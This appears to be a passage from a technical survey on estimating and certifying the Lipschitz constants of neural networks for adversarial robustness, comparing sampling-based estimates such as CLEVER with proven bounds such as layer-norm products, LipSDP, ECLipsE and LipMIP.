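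In the linear classifier, the slope of the score g along a direction v of length 1 is |w·v|, which is 2 times the absolute cosine of the angle between v and w. If one of the axes points along w, this cosine is v's component on that axis. The squares of v's 10,000 components add up to 1, and for a random direction they all have the same average, 1/10,000. The cosine is therefore typically about 1/√10,000 = 0.01 in size, and the slope about 0.02, while the true maximum is 2.

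More samples help very little. Among 512,000 random directions, the largest slope is typically about 0.1. Dividing the score of 1 by this slope gives an estimated safe distance of 10, but the decision boundary is only 0.5 away. A random direction has a slope of at least 1, half the true maximum, with probability below 10^−600.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, showed that linear classifiers withstand random noise about √d times as large as the worst-case perturbation. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, later covered more kinds of noise. The most useful version for understanding sampling comes from Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, who let the attacker look for the worst perturbation within a random subspace of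 m dimensions. If the decision boundary is at distance r, the nearest misclassified input in the subspace is at a distance of about

√(d/m) × r.

The attacker is limited to a single random direction when m = 1 and is unrestricted when m = d. In the linear example, 25 random dimensions reduce the distance to 10, which is as good as the best of 512,000 random directions. The attacker needs only 26 evaluations of the score to find this perturbation, one at the input and one along each of 25 perpendicular directions, because the score is linear and the attacker can combine the 25 slopes. A subspace with 1% of the dimensions reduces the distance to 5.

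The theorem covers a curved boundary only if it is nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary from one side without crossing it. This radius must be more than 5d/m times r, the distance to the boundary. For a single random direction (m = 1) in 10,000 dimensions (d = 10,000), the radius must be more than 50,000 times that distance.

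They tested the formula on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 random images for each network. As m fell from d to d/100, the measured distance averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. They did not run this test on single directions, where the flatness condition is hardest to meet, but they show one ImageNet picture for that case. Random noise had to be clearly visible on it before the prediction changed (√d is about 400 for such images).

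### Gradients at random points

The gradient at a point gives the direction of steepest slope there, so there is no need to search for it. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during neural network training, finds all 10,000 partial derivatives with about as much computation as a few evaluations of the network. In the linear example, a single gradient has norm 2, which is exactly the Lipschitz constant.

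Finding the steepest point is a separate problem, and random sampling does it badly for the same geometrical reason. In the linear example, the gradient norm of the loss rises from 0.538 at the centre of the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 to 1 at the point where the ball touches the decision boundary, where g = 0. For points drawn uniformly from the ball, g has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so g = 0 is 100 standard deviations below the mean. The lowest g among 512,000 points is typically about 0.953, where the gradient norm is 0.557.

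### How CLEVER works

Weng and colleagues tried to estimate the maximum from the pattern of the largest sampled values instead of relying on a sample to reach it. Their method, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), takes one image, the class c that the network predicts for it, and a target class j that an attacker might want.

1. *Choose the function.* Let g be the score of class c minus the score of class j.
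2. *Sample.* Pick 1,024 points uniformly from the ball of radius R around the image, and compute the dual norm of the gradient of g at each point.
3. *Keep the batch maximum.* Store only the largest of the 1,024 norms.
4. *Repeat.* Do this for 500 batches, which takes 512,000 gradients in total.
5. *Fit a curve.* Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima by maximum likelihood.
6. *Read off the endpoint.* This distribution has a largest possible value, which serves as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.
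7. *Divide.* The CLEVER score is g at the original image divided by the endpoint, or R if that is smaller.

The untargeted score is the smallest result from repeating the procedure for every other class. The procedure's last step uses the formula for a certified radius, with an estimate in place of a proven bound. Nicolae and colleagues explain that the score is capped at R because the estimated constant might not apply to larger perturbations.

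The fit relies on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. If the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, settles into a limiting distribution, the limit belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end. Its distribution function is

G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 from a upwards,

where a is the endpoint, b sets the spread and c the shape. Suppose, for example, that the gradient norms were spread evenly between 0 and 2. The maxima of batches of 1,024 would then pile up just below 2, approximately following this curve with a = 2, b = 0.002 and c = 1, and the fit would recover the right endpoint.

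ReLU networks do not quite meet the conditions of the theorem, so it does not justify the extrapolation for them. Weng and colleagues prove that the gradient norm of a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values, because it is constant on each linear piece. With large enough batches, every batch would contain a point from the steepest piece in the ball, so all the maxima would be equal and there would be no spread to fit. Real networks have so many pieces that this does not happen with batches of 1,024 points.

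Weng and colleagues also checked the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far the fitted curve is from the observed maxima. The curve passed for at least 93.3% of the images in every setting, and for nearly all of them in most settings. The check is lenient because they fitted the curve to the same maxima they tested it on. It also covers only the sampled values, not the endpoint beyond them. In the example with the loss, the batch maxima would look regular, but even an endpoint ten standard deviations from the mean would give an estimate of only 0.58 when the true maximum is 1.

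On one graphics card, a batch took 2.9 seconds for the ImageNet classifier MobileNet, 5.0 for ResNet-50 and 8.9 for Inception-v3, which are also ImageNet classifiers. The full 500 batches for ResNet-50 therefore take about 42 minutes per image and target class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave similar scores.

### Slopes between pairs of points

Wood and Zhang had already used extreme value theory for this purpose two decades earlier, in *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function* (1996). Their method uses slopes between pairs of sampled points instead of gradients, and likewise fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest slope from each batch. It is still in use, and *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) recommends it for estimating, from recorded data, how fast the next state of a controlled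 system can change with its current state and the action taken.

Wood and Zhang considered functions of one variable, where a pair of points can only differ to the left or to the right. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the line between two random points has a random direction, so the slopes suffer from the √d effect. Weng and colleagues ran both methods on the same networks and compared the results with the attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the nearest input that the network assigns to the target class. These are mean ℓ2 distances for the class that the network considers least likely:

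| Network | Attack | CLEVER | Pairwise slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 2.377 | 1.257 | 9.947 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.836 | 0.156 | 2.630 |

The pairwise method estimates safe distances three to four times as large as the distances at which the attack succeeded. These estimates are about 8 times the CLEVER score on MNIST and 17 times on CIFAR-10. If the class scores were linear and the method used 512,000 pairs without extrapolating, the √d effect alone would make these ratios about 6 and 12.

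### CLEVER scores above the attack distance

A CLEVER score is too high if it exceeds the distance at which an attack succeeded. Weng and colleagues tested eleven networks with three kinds of target class, and in five of these 33 combinations the mean ℓ2 score was higher than the mean attack distance.

| Network | Target class | Mean CLEVER score | Mean attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Least likely | 3.312 | 2.349 |
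| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Random | 2.565 | 1.923 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Runner-up | 1.583 | 1.404 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 1.383 | 1.128 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 0.599 | 0.262 |

The runner-up is the most likely class after the correct one and usually the easiest target. In the last row, the score is more than twice the distance at which the attack succeeded.

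A mean can also hide errors on single images. For Inception-v3, the mean scores were all below the mean attack distances, but the score exceeded the attack distance on 25% of the images for least likely targets, 23% for random targets and 15% for runner-up targets. For MobileNet and ResNet-50, the shares were at most 4%. Weng and colleagues say the excess on the Inception-v3 images was fairly small. These percentages count only the errors that one attack exposed, and a stronger attack could show that more of the scores are too high.

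There were no such errors in the ℓ∞ norm on the ImageNet networks, where the scores were much lower than the attack distances. For ResNet-50 and random targets, the mean score was 0.002, while the best attack's distance was 0.012. A wide gap makes a score less likely to be too high, but also less informative about the distance to the boundary.

CLEVER is more useful for comparing networks, though not reliable. In the untargeted ℓ2 tests on MNIST, it gave the plain convolutional network the lowest score of the four, 0.721, although the attack had to move inputs the second-largest distance to fool that network. On CIFAR-10, CLEVER and the attack ranked the same two networks as least robust but differed on which of the other two was the most robust.

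Part of the difficulty may be that the samples fall too far from the image. Weng and colleagues set the ball's radius R to 5 in all their experiments. In a ball with d dimensions, the share of the volume within distance r of the centre is (r/R)^d, so when d is large, almost all the volume is close to the surface. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, the closest of 512,000 uniform samples is typically about 4.9 away. The attack on the network with bounded ReLUs succeeded at an average distance of 2.349, so the samples were all much farther from the image than a typical successful attack.

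This could explain why that network did worst. A bounded ReLU stops rising once its input passes a fixed limit, so the very noisy images near the surface of the ball may push many units into their flat range and produce small gradients. Weng and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they noticed that this network's score depended more on the number of samples than the other networks' scores did. It also had the lowest acceptance rate in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (93.3%). A score that keeps changing as the sample grows is a warning sign, but a stable score doesn't rule out a steep region that no sample has reached.

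### Steep regions that no sample hits

Suppose the gradient norm is 2 almost everywhere in the ball, but 200 in a region that fills one ten-millionth of its volume. The probability that all 512,000 samples miss this region is

(1 − 10⁻⁷)^512,000 ≈ 0.95.

In 95% of such cases, CLEVER would estimate a Lipschitz constant of about 2 and, for a margin of 1, report a distance of 0.5. The true constant would give only 0.005. The extrapolation cannot correct this error, because the sampled values contain no information about the steep region. Sampling that region at least once with 95% probability would require about 30 million samples, which would take 41 hours for each image and target class at the speed reported for ResNet-50.

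A region with such a small volume can still be wide. In 10,000 dimensions, a ball that fills one ten-millionth of a ball of radius 5 has a radius of 4.99. A ball of radius 4.9 fills less than 10⁻⁸⁷ of the larger ball's volume, so random sampling would practically never find the smaller ball. An attacker who follows a gradient might reach it in a few steps.

### The staircase objection

It is also possible to hide steep places deliberately. In the year CLEVER appeared, Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gave a simple construction. Take an undefended network g, which may have a very large Lipschitz constant, and round its input first:

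f(x) = g(h(x)), with h(x) = ⌈cx⌉/c.

Here ⌈·⌉ rounds up to the next whole number, so h is a step function with c steps per unit. With c = 255, h reduces the input to roughly the precision of an ordinary image file, which barely changes it. But h is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient of f is zero at almost every point. CLEVER would sample 512,000 zero gradients and treat f as constant. It would then give the network a score of R, the highest possible value, even though the network is no more robust than before.

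CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase function lacks, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The resulting function is Lipschitz continuous, but if the ramps are narrow enough, the samples will almost certainly miss them.

For images, the ramps have to be very narrow, because every coordinate of every sample is another chance to hit one. In the linear example, 512,000 samples have 5.12 billion coordinates. If the ramps took up a fifth of each step, as in Goodfellow's illustration, about 2,000 of each sample's 10,000 coordinates would lie on a ramp, and the gradient norm would be about 4.5, more than double that of the classifier without the staircase. For a 95% chance that no sample hits a ramp, the ramps could take up only about 10⁻¹¹ of each step. The objection holds in principle for any number of samples, but a moderately smoothed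 staircase would not make CLEVER overestimate robustness.

Goodfellow also pointed out that computers round every number, so any function they compute is either constant or changes in jumps. This matters when a sigmoid unit, whose output levels off at 0 and 1, is so far into its flat range that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. The effect resembles the staircase, but it can arise unintentionally. CLEVER does not detect this, so a user cannot tell whether a good score means that the network is robust or that the method has failed. An average score equal to R would be suspicious, but if only some of the gradients are hidden, the score could be high and still below R.

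### What the reply answers

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) gave several answers in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. CLEVER uses the class scores, so it is not affected when their conversion to probabilities saturates. It also samples many points around the image, which helps if the gradients are masked only in a small area. For a staircase or a similar transformation h, they propose a differentiable stand-in, using BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). The network still receives the rounded image h(x), but the gradient calculation treats h as if it returned its input unchanged. This requires the user to know that the transformation is there, but Weng and colleagues say they intend CLEVER for designers who can inspect the whole network.

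They tested this on a 121-layer DenseNet with 100 ImageNet images and two transformations. One reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. The mean ℓ2 scores were:

| Target class | No transformation | 3 bits per channel | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 |

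With the stand-in, neither transformation raised the score, so gradient masking did not make the network appear more robust. Goodfellow had already conceded that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if the user knew about the staircase and removed it, and the reply provides a working procedure based on that idea.

The stand-in leaves out the network's jumps, which an attacker can exploit when the steps are coarse. Suppose we put a staircase with steps of 1/8, about the size that 3 bits allow, in front of the linear classifier, and the score is still 1 after rounding. Pushing one coordinate down past the edge of its step lowers the score by 0.02/8 = 0.0025, so pushing 400 coordinates is enough to reach the decision boundary. If the coordinates are spread evenly within their steps, the 400 closest to an edge are all within 0.005 of it, and the whole perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.06.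 CLEVER with the stand-in would estimate 0.5, which is more than eight times too high. The stand-in is a much better approximation when the steps are as fine as Goodfellow's.

Using class scores does not help with saturated units in the middle of the network, and sampling many points helps only if most of them lie outside the masked area. The reply also does not answer Goodfellow's main point, that an estimate of a bound is not a bound. The Inception-v3 results had already shown this for a network with no defence that could mask its gradients.

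The same paper introduces a second-order version of CLEVER for networks with smooth activation functions. It uses the exact gradient norm b at the image and estimates only the largest curvature a in the ball. For a margin γ, the estimated safe distance is

(−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a, or R if that is smaller.

As a approaches zero, this becomes γ/b, which is 0.5 for the linear classifier. On a CIFAR-10 network with 72.6% accuracy, the original version averaged 0.057 for least likely targets and the second-order version averaged 0.051, while the attack needed a distance of 0.310. For random targets, the averages were 0.049 and 0.036. Both versions were well below the attack distance on this network. However, the second-order version also estimates the largest curvature from random samples, which can miss a sharply curved region just as they can miss a steep one.

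Some later papers overstate what CLEVER provides. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) lists extreme value estimation among the approaches with statistical guarantees, which it defines as having a quantitative bound on the error, but CLEVER has no such bound. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) cites CLEVER as an example of work that aims to compute tighter upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant, although the same passage correctly says that CLEVER estimates that constant.

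### Searching for steep places

Gradient ascent can search for the steepest point directly. For the linear classifier's loss, the gradient norm grows as the score falls, so ascent from the centre of the ball moves straight towards the decision boundary and reaches the true maximum of 1. The largest gradient norm among 512,000 random points was 0.557.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) used this kind of search to check the Lipschitz constants of common activation functions. The results supported the paper's proofs that the constant is 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities, where some earlier papers had given 1.

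For ReLU networks, ascent on the gradient norm does not work, because the norm is constant on each linear piece and so gives no direction to move in. A search can instead maximise the slope between the original input and a second point, because this slope changes smoothly as the second point moves within a piece. Unlike the PGD search used for the empirical Lipschitz constant, this search maximises the slope directly. It can still get stuck at a local maximum, and it fails on a staircase function unless the user replaces the function with a differentiable substitute.

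*Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) used projected gradient ascent to estimate the Lipschitz constant of a generative model that traces lines. The paper describes this kind of adversarial search as common practice. It used 30 test runs for each problem length from 1 to 50. The largest estimate rose with length at first, then levelled off at around 400 from length 30. The overall maximum was 580. The paper cites this as support for its assumption that the Lipschitz constant is bounded. The evidence is weak, since each estimate is only a lower bound on the true constant. The estimates could also level off because the search finds a smaller share of the steep places in longer problems.

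### Adaptive sampling and other recent methods

Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, combine random sampling with a search. Their algorithm starts with the whole input region and computes gradient norms at random points. At intervals, it cuts the most promising part of the region in half along its longest side. It always samples next from the part with the highest value of

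largest norm so far + c × √(ln(t + 1)/n) × spread,

where t is the number of samples taken in total, n the number taken in that part, and c a constant. The second term is large for parts that have few samples or highly variable gradients, so the algorithm does not neglect them. Nazarov and colleagues state plainly that the result is always a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

With 60,000 samples on small networks, this method came closer to the true constant than uniform sampling did. Dividing the region into equal parts in advance made hardly any difference. In another test on untrained networks, sampled estimates closely followed the exact values, while a method that computes upper bounds overestimated them substantially. Within 60 seconds, the sampling algorithm could handle 704 hidden units, while the exact method could handle 192.

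These networks mostly had few inputs, and the advantage may not carry over to images. In the main comparison, the algorithm made its cuts after 2, 4, 8, 16 samples and so on, which allows only 15 cuts in 60,000 samples. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so most coordinates would never be cut. Nazarov and colleagues did test networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, and for one of the larger ones the upper bound was at least 356% above their estimate. The exact value was unknown, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the upper bound being too high and how much from the estimate being too low.

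For small piecewise linear networks, researchers can check sampled estimates against exact constants, which *ExLipBaB* (2026) computes in seconds or minutes. No such check exists for large models. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) uses sampled gradient norms to compare the smoothness of language models whose weights have been compressed to very few bits, but notes that these norms only reflect the gradient at particular points. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) applies extreme value theory to a related problem, estimating the largest error of a network that approximates a continuous function. Like the steepest slope, this error is an endpoint beyond the observed data.

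Other evaluation methods avoid estimating a slope. GREAT Score needs only forward passes through the network and uses a generative model to assess robustness over a whole data distribution, so it does not give a safe radius for a particular image. *GF-Score* (2026) splits GREAT Score by class. For 17 CIFAR-10 models, it found that the more robust models tended to have larger differences between their most and least robust classes.

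*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends combining several attacks that each search for the nearest misclassified input, and plotting the share of inputs still classified correctly as the allowed perturbation grows. The paper notes that this curve is also an estimate, but like any accuracy measured with attacks, it can only be too high. A CLEVER score can err in either direction, and there is no way to tell which from the score alone.

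## Proven upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant

Unlike CLEVER, a method that works from a network's weights can give an upper bound on the network's slope that is guaranteed to hold at every input. The bound may be far above the true Lipschitz constant, and most research on such bounds aims to lower them while keeping the computation manageable.

### The product of layer norms

The simplest bound is the one that Szegedy and colleagues used on AlexNet. A standard network alternates linear layers, which multiply their input by a weight matrix W and add a bias, with activation functions such as ReLU. The bound multiplies the largest slopes of all the layers, and the proof takes four steps:

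1. The biases cancel when we compare two inputs u and v, so a linear layer turns the difference u − v into W(u − v). Its ℓ2 length is at most ‖W‖ × ‖u − v‖, where the *spectral norm* ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector.
2. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, so this step does not lengthen the difference.
3. If f has Lipschitz constant L_f and g has L_g, then ‖g(f(u)) − g(f(v))‖ ≤ L_g ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L_g L_f ‖u − v‖.
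4. Applying step 3 to every layer in turn shows that the network's constant is at most ‖W_1‖ × ‖W_2‖ × … × ‖W_L‖.

For the one-layer linear classifier, the bound is 2 and exact. With two layers, it can be very loose. Suppose the first layer is diag(10, 0.1) and the second is diag(0.1, 10). Each has norm 10, so the bound is 100. But the two layers together return their input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, and it is still 1 with a ReLU between them. Stacking five such pairs raises the bound to ten billion and leaves the true constant at 1.

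The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Luo and colleagues describe a calculation by Virmaux and Scaman (2018) for wide layers that each have one dominant direction, unrelated to those of their neighbours. Accounting for the mismatch lowers the bound by a factor of about π at each boundary between layers, or about 30,000 for ten layers. In real networks the directions are not independent. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, cite measurements in which the product was too high by factors from about 100 to more than 10^20.

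Some of this excess comes from how the weights are scaled. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Dividing a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 therefore leaves the function unchanged. In the two-layer example, doing this to the first unit and the reverse to the second turns both matrices into the identity, and the bound drops from 100 to 1. Kuang and colleagues searched for the best rescaling of a three-layer network for MNIST with 100 units per layer. In 31 seconds, their search lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94.

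Rescaling cannot remove all of the excess. Kuang and colleagues give the example y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, z is always zero and the true Lipschitz constant is 0, but the product of the two layers' constants is a million.

### Computing the norm of a layer

Under the ℓ∞ norm, a layer's largest stretch is easy to compute, because it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of W. The spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of W, is harder. According to Luo and colleagues, computing it exactly takes on the order of m³ operations for an m × m matrix. Most people use *power iteration* instead. It starts from a random vector v of length 1, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most, and the length of Wv is the estimate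 of the spectral norm.

Since v has length 1, the length of Wv is at most the spectral norm of W. The estimate therefore approaches the norm from below and is too small if the iteration stops early. Convergence is slow if the second-largest singular value is close to the largest. Suppose a layer has one singular value of 2 and 99 of 1.9, and v starts with equal components in all 100 directions. After ten rounds, the estimate is 1.907. For ten such layers, the product of the estimates is 638, which is not an upper bound if the layers are aligned, because the true constant is then 2^10 = 1,024.

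A robustness guarantee is invalid if it relies on a Lipschitz bound that is too low, whereas a bound that is too high only weakens it. Networks built to have a known Lipschitz constant can have the same problem if training divides each weight matrix by an underestimate of its norm.

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) introduced *Gram iteration* as an alternative to power iteration that approaches the spectral norm from above. Each step replaces the current matrix G with GᵀG, which squares every singular value. After k steps, the square root of the sum of the squared entries is at least the largest singular value of the resulting matrix, so taking its 2^k-th root gives an upper bound on the original matrix's norm. The bound approaches the norm as k grows because the largest singular value soon dominates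 the sum.

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.901 | 19.01 |
| 5 | 1.903 | 2.049 |
| 6 | 1.903 | 2.002 |
| 10 | 1.907 | 2.000 |

These values are for the layer above, whose true norm is 2. A Gram step takes more computation because it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector. But the bound is valid after every step, apart from rounding errors.

Writing out the whole matrix of a convolutional layer is impractical. With 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, the matrix has 65,536 rows. If the convolution wraps around the edges of the image, a Fourier transform splits the matrix into 1,024 separate matrices of size 64 × 64, one per frequency, and the layer's norm is the largest of their norms. Delattre and colleagues use this structure and report that their method is more precise and faster than earlier ones.

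### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

A ReLU network is linear across any region of inputs that switch on the same units, so each pattern of on and off units corresponds to one matrix. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm among the matrices whose patterns some input produces. A network with 100 hidden units has 2^100 conceivable patterns, and the difficulty is finding out which ones occur.

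Kuang and colleagues show that the constant can depend heavily on a single pattern. They add a unit that responds only when another unit's value lies in a chosen interval, and give it a large outgoing weight, such as a million. If some input drives the value into that interval, the network is a million times steeper than if none does. Computing the constant therefore requires determining whether any such input exists.

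Luo and colleagues cite a proof by Virmaux and Scaman that computing the Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The result is about the worst case over large regions. Kuang and colleagues note that in a small enough ball, one can compute the local constant to any accuracy in polynomial time.

### Semidefinite programming

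LipSDP, by Fazlyab and colleagues (2019), bounds the global ℓ2 constant using a fact about ReLUs that the product ignores. Compare two inputs, and let Δz be the change in what a ReLU receives and Δa the change in what it returns. The product bound uses only the fact that Δa is no larger than Δz in size. But a ReLU also never moves in the opposite direction to its input, so

Δa (Δz − Δa) ≥ 0.

LipSDP gives each unit i a non-negative multiplier λ_i and looks for the smallest t such that

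t‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² ≥ 2 Σ λ_i Δa_i (Δz_i − Δa_i)

for every conceivable Δx and Δa, where Δx and Δy are the changes in the network's input and output. In a real network the right-hand side is never negative, so ‖Δy‖ is at most √t × ‖Δx‖, and √t is an upper bound. The condition is equivalent to a certain matrix having no negative eigenvalues, and semidefinite programming is the standard way to optimise under such a constraint.

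In the two-layer example, the multipliers 0.01 and 100 give t = 1, which is exact. A version of LipSDP that needs less computation uses a single multiplier for all the units in a layer. It gives a bound of about 50, because no single multiplier suits both units.

The original paper also had a more general version with multipliers for pairs of units. It wrongly assumed that the difference between two ReLUs also has a slope between 0 and 1. Suppose one ReLU is on and its input and output both rise by 1, while the other stays off as its input rises by 2. The difference between their inputs falls by 1, but the difference between their outputs rises by 1. A bound that relies on this assumption can be too low. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses only one multiplier per unit, which avoids the counterexamples other researchers found.

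The valid version of LipSDP still overestimates the Lipschitz constant because it ignores the biases. For example, f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) equals x for positive x and zero otherwise, so its constant is 1. Changing one bias gives ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x − 2), which has slope 3 between x = 0 and x = 1, where only the first unit is active. Both functions have the same weights, so LipSDP must give them the same bound, which is at least 3. The product of the weight norms is √13 × √2 ≈ 5.1. Kuang and colleagues prove that the excess from ignoring biases can grow in proportion to the number of units in a layer and multiply from layer to layer.

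LipSDP's matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit, so the computation it needs grows steeply with depth. ECLipsE, by Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), splits the problem into a sequence of smaller ones, each involving two consecutive layers, and passes a single matrix summarising the earlier layers from each one to the next. The split itself does not loosen the bound, but ECLipsE also has to fix each layer's multipliers before it reaches the later layers, which usually makes the bound somewhat looser. Its running time grows linearly with depth, and *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth.

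On the MNIST network that Kuang and colleagues rescaled, ECLipsE gave a bound of 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Rescaling alone achieved more than half of ECLipsE's improvement over the plain product in about a tenth of the time. Kuang and colleagues add that the difference between the two bounds nearly disappears in some cases, such as for networks trained with an adaptive optimiser.

### Exact and local methods

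Within a perturbation ball, many units are always on or always off, so a local bound has to cover fewer activation patterns than a global one.

Jordan and Dimakis's exact method, LipMIP, gives each undecided ReLU a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Linear inequalities tie these variables to the input, which excludes on/off patterns that no input in the region can produce. The chain rule gives the gradient for each pattern, and an integer-programming solver finds the pattern with the largest gradient norm. The result is exact for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, but in the worst case the search time doubles with every undecided unit. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, say that LipMIP handles up to tens of neurons.

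Shi and colleagues' own method gives up exactness for speed. It bounds the local ℓ∞ constant as follows:

1. Compute a lower and an upper limit for the input of every ReLU, valid throughout the ball.
2. A ReLU whose input is always positive has slope 1, and one whose input is always negative has slope 0. The slope of any other ReLU can be anything from 0 to 1.
3. Work backwards from the output, multiplying by slopes and weights as in the chain rule. At an undecided ReLU, enclose the result between two linear functions of the derivative that arrives from the layer above.
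4. Use these functions to bound the sum of the absolute derivatives with respect to all the input coordinates.

Two older methods, Fast-Lip and RecurJac, also sort the units this way, but they bound the derivative at an undecided unit with a plain interval. This discards information about how the derivatives vary together, which Shi and colleagues' linear functions partly preserve. If time remains, Shi and colleagues' method also picks an undecided unit, computes separate bounds for the cases where it is on and off, and keeps the larger bound. Repeating this *branch-and-bound* step tightens the result.

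Sorting the units is enough to solve two of the earlier examples. For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x − 2) on the interval from 4 to 6, both units are always on, so the slope is 3 − 2 = 1. For ReLU(−1000 × ReLU(1000x)), the outer unit's input is never positive, so the local bound is 0 instead of a million.

Shi and colleagues report bounds comparable to the exact values on tiny networks and tighter bounds than earlier approximate methods on larger ones. Their method also handles practical convolutional networks that previous local methods could not.

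### Results since 2025

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) combines semidefinite programming with local information. At each layer, the method bounds how much each unit's input can vary while the network's input stays within the ball. It uses these bounds to narrow the range of possible activation slopes, then solves a small problem for that layer. Narrowing the ranges can never worsen the best bound from the full problem over all layers.

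They compared several methods on randomly generated networks with five inputs. LipSDP handled up to 25 layers of 40 units within ten minutes, but it took over an hour on larger networks with 30 to 70 layers. It could finish these only by splitting the network into blocks of ten layers and multiplying the blocks' bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of the product bound. The new method did not need to split the networks. For one network with 40 layers, its bound was more than ten million times lower than that of LipSDP with splitting. Part of this difference arises because the new method's bound is local and LipSDP's is global, and the network was nearly flat in the chosen ball.

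The gain depends on the size of the ball. For a network with 30 layers of 128 units, the product of the norms was 3.07 × 10^10, while the gradient norm at the centre of the ball was 0.0015. As Xu and Sivaranjani reduced the radius from 5 to 1/3125, their local bound fell by many orders of magnitude to nearly 0.0015. No upper bound can be lower than the gradient norm, so the result was almost exact in the smallest balls. In a large ball, few units are always on or always off, and they recommend a global method that needs less computation instead.

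They also tested a network trained on MNIST with a penalty on its derivatives. The product bound was 236.4. Replacing it with the local bounds made the average certified radius 6.14 times as large.

A method with a correct proof can still return a wrong bound if the solver stops too soon or rounds badly. Xu and Sivaranjani therefore check that each layer's solution satisfies the constraint. If it doesn't, they use a simpler version with an explicit formula, which gives a looser bound but needs no solver.

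| Method | Region and norm | Networks handled | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | Global, ℓ2 | Very large | Up to 10^20 times too high or worse |
| LipSDP | Global, ℓ2 | 25 layers of 40 units in ten minutes | Among the tightest global bounds |
| ECLipsE | Global, ℓ2 | 70 layers of 100 units | Somewhat looser than LipSDP |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | Local, ℓ2 | 70 layers of 100 units | Almost exact in very small balls |
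| LipMIP | Local, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | Tens of units | Exact |
| Shi and colleagues | Local, ℓ∞ | Practical convolutional networks | Close to exact on tiny networks |

### The gap between estimates and bounds

For large trained networks, the product is often the only upper bound anyone has computed. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared it with the steepest gradient they found at real images. For ResNet50, using 200,000 ImageNet images, the product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger. It was already around 10^27 before training. For a vision transformer, they could report only the steepest gradient, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

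The lower bound also takes a lot of computation. Calculating it on all of ImageNet would require about 1.2 million matrices of derivatives, each with 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Khromov and Singh estimate that this takes almost as much computation as training the network.

Khromov and Singh argue that the lower figure is much closer to what they call the *effective* Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope on the data and in its neighbourhood. Their clearest evidence is a small classifier with two input coordinates and three classes. The steepest gradient at a training point was 135.8, and the product bound was 389.1. The largest gradient they found at a million points spread over the whole input square was 144.2. The gradient was steepest along the decision boundaries, and the training points came close to these.

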